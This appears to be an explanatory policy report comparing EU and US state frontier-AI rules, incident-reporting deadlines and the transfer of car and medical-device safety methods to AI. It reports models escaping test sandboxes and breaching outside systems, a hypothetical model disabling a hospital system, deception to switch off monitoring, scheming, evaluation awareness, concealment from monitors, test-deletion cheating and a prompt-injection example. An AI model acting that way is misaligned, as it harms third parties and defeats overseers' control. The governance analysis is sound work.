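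NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and drafts guidance on evaluation. NIST published a second draft of its guidance on managing the misuse of general-purpose models in January 2025, and a draft on automated benchmark tests a year later. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members evaluate models and set thresholds. Because it is an industry group, national standards bodies don't vote on its reports as they do on ISO documents.

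These documents can influence what the law requires even though none of them binds anyone directly, because all three state laws make large developers explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California must also consider thresholds used in international standards and federal rules when it reviews its definitions each year. The EU code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

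*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a separate US federal framework from August 2026 for testing models before release. Companies can submit models to the government up to 30 days before release. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

### Where the scopes and words differ

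| | EU AI Act and code | California, New York and Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates, whatever their revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The six companies that signed |
| The risk that matters | Systemic risk: a significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale | Catastrophic risk: a model contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
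| Reportable incident | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Loss of control or tampering with model weights that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by the model | No duty to report incidents to the government |

The state definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the table shows. It covers only risks from a model that provides expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. The EU code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, such as a model deceiving large numbers of people to change their beliefs. The state laws have no such requirement.

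If thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody is hurt, a signatory to the EU code has five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. The three states don't count this as a critical safety incident, because their definitions include theft only when it causes death or bodily injury. If a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to switch off its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to all three states even if no harm follows. Under the EU code, this could be just a near miss, which needs no separate report.

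California has two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one for company reports excludes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, while the one in the chapter on whistleblowers includes them. An engineer whose job is to prevent such thefts can therefore have legal protection as a whistleblower, although the company would not have to report the theft.

### One incident under four sets of rules

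Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

An invented incident with worse consequences involves a large developer that signed the EU code and offers a model in Europe and all three states. Its engineers also use the model to write software. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, they discover that over the weekend the model left its restricted environment, entered a European hospital's network and shut down the system that sends test results to doctors. Two patients received treatment too late and suffered serious injuries. The hospital has since restored the system, and the engineers have cut off the model's access.

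The company has to report this to the three states even though the injuries happened in Europe. All three define loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident, with no restriction on where the injury occurs.

| Rule | Time limit | Latest time in the example | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police |
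| EU code, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | 2 days | 3 March | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| New York | 72 hours | 4 March, 9 a.m. | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 4 March, 9 a.m. | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 March | As above for the EU |
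| EU code, for a death | 10 days | 11 March | As above for the EU |
| EU code, for serious harm to health | 15 days | 16 March | As above for the EU |
| California | 15 days | 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |

If the danger is over, the New York and Illinois deadlines come first. The EU report is due two days later because the incident was a cybersecurity breach as well as an injury. But if the engineers can't rule out that the model left harmful code in the hospital's network, patients may still be in imminent danger, and the 24-hour limits apply.

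The EU deadline for reporting a death is ambiguous in a case like this. The company has ten days from when it learns that its model was involved in the incident. If one of the patients dies on 10 March, the company could have one day left, or another ten if the death counts as a new incident. Reporting the death immediately would meet either deadline.

The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and New York's law also refers to the moment the developer determines that one has occurred. The EU periods can begin when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. If engineers suspect the model on Monday and confirm on Friday that it was the cause, a company that waits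 for proof could miss three deadlines.

The EU also expects follow-up reports. If the company files on 6 March and the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 15 April, the final report is due by 14 June. The states allow developers to amend their reports but set no schedule for doing so.

The hospital outage might eventually trigger another reporting deadline. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the duty to report incidents with general-purpose models from the duty that covers high-risk AI systems, such as the tumour detector. If a device maker had built the model into such a product, it could have to file its own report once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

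### A single procedure for all of them

A company could try to write one procedure that is strict enough for every regime:

1. Start the clock when anyone has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model was involved.
2. Check at once for imminent danger to people, and alert the right authority within 24 hours if there is any.
3. Compare the incident with both the state and the EU definitions, and record the reasons for each decision.
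4. Send the initial reports within 48 hours.
5. Update the EU report every four weeks, and send the same new facts to the states.
6. Send the EU its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.
7. Keep the records for at least five years.

A developer can use one form for all the initial reports. The EU code requires seven items at this stage: the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the material that shows its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. These cover the date and short description that the states require. For the states, the form must also include why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it arose from internal use. The root cause analysis can wait for a later EU report.

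Under this procedure, California would receive its report up to 13 days before the deadline, and the report might contain mistakes. That risk seems acceptable because developers can correct a report, and the laws' bans on misleading statements don't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company should not report an event to every regulator just because one requires it. That would overwhelm state officials with reports of thefts and outages that their laws don't cover, and could reveal security weaknesses to more people than necessary.

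An incident can also trigger duties beyond reporting it. If it suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the EU code requires the company to reassess its framework. If the company then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval. California and New York require the company to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The people who handle incidents therefore need a way to alert whoever maintains the framework.

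### When compliance with one regime counts for another

The state laws let a developer replace some of its duties by following a federal rule, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to designate a federal rule? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, where one meets the conditions |
| What can the federal rule replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
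| Extra condition | None | The state gets copies of the federal reports at the same time | The federal rule must also require independent audits |

The White House Accord would be a poor candidate because it includes no incident reporting. A future federal guidance document could qualify even if it were voluntary. Once a developer declared that it would follow the document to satisfy state law, breaking it would violate state law, so the document could become enforceable in three states without Congress passing anything.

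The clauses cover only federal rules. A full report to the AI Office doesn't excuse a developer from reporting to California, even though the EU code requires more information. A report to New York doesn't count in Illinois either, although both states set a 72-hour limit.

In all three states, a developer can save more work by including its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that companies already publish with a new model. Illinois also asks for large developers' risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and a company that uses that format can publish the same version everywhere.

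The safety framework can also serve several regimes. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an outline for a framework that marks which parts come from the EU code or the AI Act. A developer could turn the outline into a small crosswalk by adding a column for the ten subjects in the state laws. But if it combined the rules in one framework, a promise written to satisfy the voluntary EU code would be part of the framework that California can enforce, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it.

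## Which methods from cars and medicine carry over to frontier AI?

A frontier developer can report one incident to several regulators on a single form because the form does not depend on the model's intended use. Most safety methods for cars and medical devices, however, assume that engineers know the product's intended use, where it will operate and roughly how it could hurt people. They also assume that one company is responsible for the product and that someone outside the company can reject its safety evidence.

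| Condition | Pedestrian braking or tumour detection | Frontier model by itself | Product built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | Yes | No | Usually, though it may be broad |
| Bounded operating environment | Yes | No | Partly, if the maker restricts the product's access |
| Known kinds of harm | Mostly | Some | More, because the users and tasks are clearer |
| Responsible maker | Yes | Yes, for the model | Yes, but it shares responsibility with the model's developer |
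| Authority that can reject the evidence | Yes, before sale or afterwards | Mostly after release, with no agreed test | Yes in regulated sectors, rarely elsewhere |

A frontier developer sells the same model to law firms, hospitals and game studios. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for adopting the method, leaves out the companies that build products on these models, even though those companies are the ones that know the intended use. Teichmann, a lawyer who studies how the EU AI Act divides duties along this chain, recommends that ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC develop standards to support it.

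A product maker can restrict what a model has access to, but the restrictions have to work even before the product is sold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. A prototype car doesn't try to leave its test track, so vehicle standards can concentrate on the roads where customers drive.

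Developers know some of the possible harms and often use capability thresholds to manage them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. This describes what the model can do, but a hazard analysis would also cover who could get hurt, how badly and how often.

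Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should look for. Some researchers count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under this definition, a model that learned the wrong goal would become hazardous only once the expected damage was large enough. ISO/IEC Guide 51 avoids this problem by treating any potential source of harm as a hazard and rating the severity of the harm afterwards.

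The last condition is less strict than it looks, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. But once the braking rule applies, the US regulator can buy a car, run the pedestrian test and require a recall if the car fails. The EU's AI Office can enforce the law against a frontier developer, but it has no agreed test of this kind. Inside the company, executives usually make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

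### A coding agent in the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle

Suppose a developer turns a frontier model into an agent that fixes bugs. It reads a customer's code, runs commands, changes files and downloads software from the internet. The steps that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out for AI in cars fit this product unevenly:

| Step | What the agent's developer could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system and its inputs | List the agent's tools and permissions | Stalls, because nobody can list what the agent will read |
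| Derive safety requirements from hazards | Limit the rate of destructive commands | Stalls, because the harm depends on the customer |
| Control the data | Record the source of each training task | Works, except for much of the initial training text |
| Build an assurance argument | Link each claim to tests and safeguards | Works, if the claims are specific |
| Monitor the product in use | Log and check every command | Works, perhaps better than in a car |

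The braking team can describe its images with a short list of conditions. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six distances and ten kinds of pedestrian give 1,200 combinations, and the team can collect images of each. The agent's developer has no such list and also faces attackers, who can hide an instruction in a file that the agent will read, such as a comment telling it to send the customer's passwords to a website.

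Setting a requirement seems easier at first. Suppose the agent handles a million tasks a day and the developer will accept one serious unauthorised action a year, or one in 365 million tasks. If a separate monitor blocks 99% of such actions, the agent may attempt one in every 3.65 million tasks. By the formula used earlier for test driving, about 11 million tasks without an attempt would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the agent stays within that limit. The agent would finish them in 11 days, whereas the test fleet in the braking example needed more than three years.

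However, the developer had to invent the limit of one action a year. Deleting a database is a nuisance in a student's project and could kill someone in a hospital, and the developer doesn't know which databases customers will connect. A carmaker can rate a collision because it knows what the vehicle is and where people drive it. For the agent, the customer or a company that builds a narrower product on the agent has to do that part of the analysis.

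The 11 days of evidence also count only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The monitor must also be as good at catching the worst actions as the minor ones, which would not be true if the agent concealed what it was doing.

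Chen and colleagues report a similar difficulty with cars in which one AI model handles the whole driving task. They think developers can't rely on standards alone to justify such a system, because validated standards for it don't exist yet.

Data control is more promising. The developer can keep test problems out of the training set and remove exercises that reward cheating, such as those where deleting a failing test counts as fixing the bug. It has less control over the vast body of text the model first learns from. Feakins and colleagues give the example of weapons-related information, which developers can't completely remove from so much text.

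Monitoring suits the agent well because software can log every command. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The company's new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low-severity.

### Expiry dates

An ISO Publicly Available Specification (PAS) lasts six years at most, so its committee can't ignore it indefinitely. Frontier developers need to revisit their rules sooner. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, which it admitted were outdated, in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. A review date might have prompted the rewrite before the incident happened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for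 periodic updates among the common features of company policies, but such plans don't make the old version expire.

Expiry could also do harm. When a PAS on AI in cars lapses, carmakers still have ISO 26262 and vehicle law. If a frontier safety law lapsed, there might be no other standard or law to fall back on, and a company that disliked the law would only have to delay its replacement. Replacements can easily run late, as the EU's AI standards did.

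Lawmakers can reduce this risk by keeping the duties and letting the methods expire. For example, a developer might have a permanent duty to assess whether its model can help build weapons, while a regulator might accept a particular test as evidence for only two years. The duty would still protect the public after the test expired, and companies would have a reason to help write a better test.

### Precedence rules

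Frontier developers must also manage conflicting definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act in its definition of "systemic" risks. The company's older Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm, which the 2025 version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people could be catastrophic under Californian law but would fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Staff who decide on a release need to know which definition applies.

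A company could settle conflicts between definitions internally with a rule like the one in ISO/PAS 8800, under which safety definitions prevail over general AI ones. But it might choose the more convenient definition, and it can't rank one government's law below another's. So it should use precedence rules for its internal vocabulary and meet every legal definition that applies to it. OpenAI's combined definition does the latter. However, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes systemic risk only as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which leaves out the broader EU meaning. Staff who learned the rules from a summary like that could overlook risks such as large-scale manipulation.

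### Change plans for model updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan that lets a device maker retrain its model within set limits. Frontier developers update their models often, so a similar arrangement could avoid repeated reviews. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, according to Blockport, is a report on each model that the company reassesses every six months and revises after later training changes the model. This keeps the records current, but no outsider agrees in advance which changes are acceptable.

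Updates to a general-purpose model can have effects well beyond their purpose, and a developer can't write a plan for abilities it doesn't foresee. Training a tumour detector on more mammograms changes how well it finds tumours, but training an agent on more programming exercises could make it better at breaking into networks as well as fixing bugs.

A narrow plan could still work. It might let the agent's developer train the model on more programming languages, provided that unauthorised actions don't become more common and the model stays below the thresholds on tests of dangerous capabilities. A much larger training run would need a full review, as would giving the agent new tools or wider internet access. As with medical devices, the developer should compare each update with the version that reviewers first examined.

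Someone would also have to approve the plan, and frontier AI has no counterpart to the FDA. An outside assessor could check that the developer followed its plan but couldn't stop a release that violated it. Until a regulator can block such a release, change plans probably transfer the least well of these methods.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases, also known as assurance cases, an "aspirational north star". It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It acknowledged that these documents are harder to make rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier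 AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, support using safety cases for AI but object to how AI researchers have used them. Many published examples base the claim that a model is safe to release on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds at the blades supply only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision the company has already made.

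They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A deeper problem is that frontier developers, unlike carmakers, mostly can't derive safety requirements from established standards. A developer could therefore present a tidy case that shows only that it met a target it chose itself.

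Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks developers should focus on gathering evidence instead of building safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to gather evidence, as long as the work starts early. Their example starts with the goal that a system should not lead to a catastrophe. It has one branch for help with weapons of mass destruction and another for a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power, also recommends doing risk work before the final training run, partly because this reduces the burden later.

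OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism because they apply during training, and they also cover operating practices and incident investigation. The company still has to justify the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10% of tests to under 1%. At a rate of 1%, a coding agent that performed a million tasks a day would scheme 10,000 times a day. Everyday work presumably provokes scheming less often than those tests did, but the company would need evidence for that, and someone would have to accept the remaining risk.

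### Dividing responsibility for risk

Carmakers can assign each hazard to an engineer, and the EU code of practice asks for something similar at the level of the whole company. Its Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published on 28 October, interprets that commitment, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. The developer of the coding agent might divide the work like this:

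| Responsibility | Possible holder | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of the agent team | Keep unauthorised actions within the limit and lead the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Central risk team | Advise the agent team and check how it manages its risks |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditors, perhaps with outside help | Test whether the controls work and report to the board |
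| Risk oversight | Board committee | Question the executives and demand changes if the evidence is poor |

Dividing responsibility can also weaken it if each team assumes that another has checked the monitor. Overlapping standards carry the same risk. All four groups work for a company that wants to release its product, so the auditors may hesitate to embarrass the executives who decide their budgets.

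A company can reduce the first problem by naming one owner for each risk and making the others responsible for checking that owner's work. The code helps with the second by requiring enough staff, money, information and computing power for each role. Auditors who can't run the model, for instance, have to rely on the agent team's own tests. Frontier developers can adopt this method almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on a known intended use or a bounded environment, though it doesn't determine how much risk the board should accept.

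### Embedded assessors in place of certifiers

Carmakers hire certifiers, and makers of higher-risk medical devices in the EU need a notified body. Frontier developers have instead begun bringing outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower assignment.

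In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, including how far AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can require redactions |
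| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls and whether anyone would notice | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff; what they say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Access limited to what OpenAI agrees for that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
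| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside access has already given the public useful information. A METR report on how much AI speeds up model development at Anthropic raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful models on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

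Publication is a harder problem. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least say which findings depended on redacted material. Certifiers' reports on cars and medical devices are often confidential too, but a regulator can usually demand to see them, whereas Transluce's unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

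The companies also decide much of what the assessors examine. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published its own priorities and principles for outside assessment, including time to fix problems before publication. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The researcher Sydney Von Arx complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that conversations with staff matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots.

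OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum conditions for evaluators, is at least a starting point. Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. On independence, the contrast with certification is smaller than this suggests, since manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, while Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Gyges is right about authority, because a notified body can refuse a certificate and keep a tumour detector off the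 EU market, but METR can only publish its disagreement. Embedded assessors can therefore do much of a certifier's investigative work, but they could replace a certifier only if a regulator gave their findings legal consequences.

### Should standards bodies govern frontier AI?

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued early on that international standards could spread good practice among AI developers and build trust between countries. Companies already take part in standards bodies, and buyers can demand compliance across borders without a treaty. Cihon also warned that market pressure would not be enough for research practices far removed from any sale. That warning fits frontier AI well, because customers can ask how an agent performs but may never learn how its developer contained an earlier version during training.

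OpenAI now makes a similar case for moving quickly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), proposes that frontier developers start on voluntary standards at once, beginning with how they monitor their models, while Congress works on mandatory rules. He acknowledges that the leading developers currently set most of their own rules.

Critics of standards fear that this arrangement would continue under another name. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Gornet's finding that technical definitions contain value judgements supports this argument. Frontier developers have most of the relevant data and experts, so they could influence a standards committee even more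 than carmakers influence theirs.

Others worry about standardising methods too early. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case has to change with the system and its surroundings. But they also want industry standards for particular hazards, since developers currently have little to derive requirements from. Lehane argues that harmonising rules doesn't mean "freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI's policy paper likewise proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience, which is how a PAS works. This approach is persuasive only if the first version expires or someone outside the industry can force a revision, because early requirements could otherwise become locked in.

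Both objections are weaker against standards for measurement and disclosure. A committee could specify how to count an agent's unauthorised actions, what an assessor must be able to see, and how to report a redaction. Companies could use such a document within a year or two and revise it as testing improves. How many unauthorised actions are acceptable in a hospital is a political choice, which legislators or regulators should make even if engineers supply the numbers.
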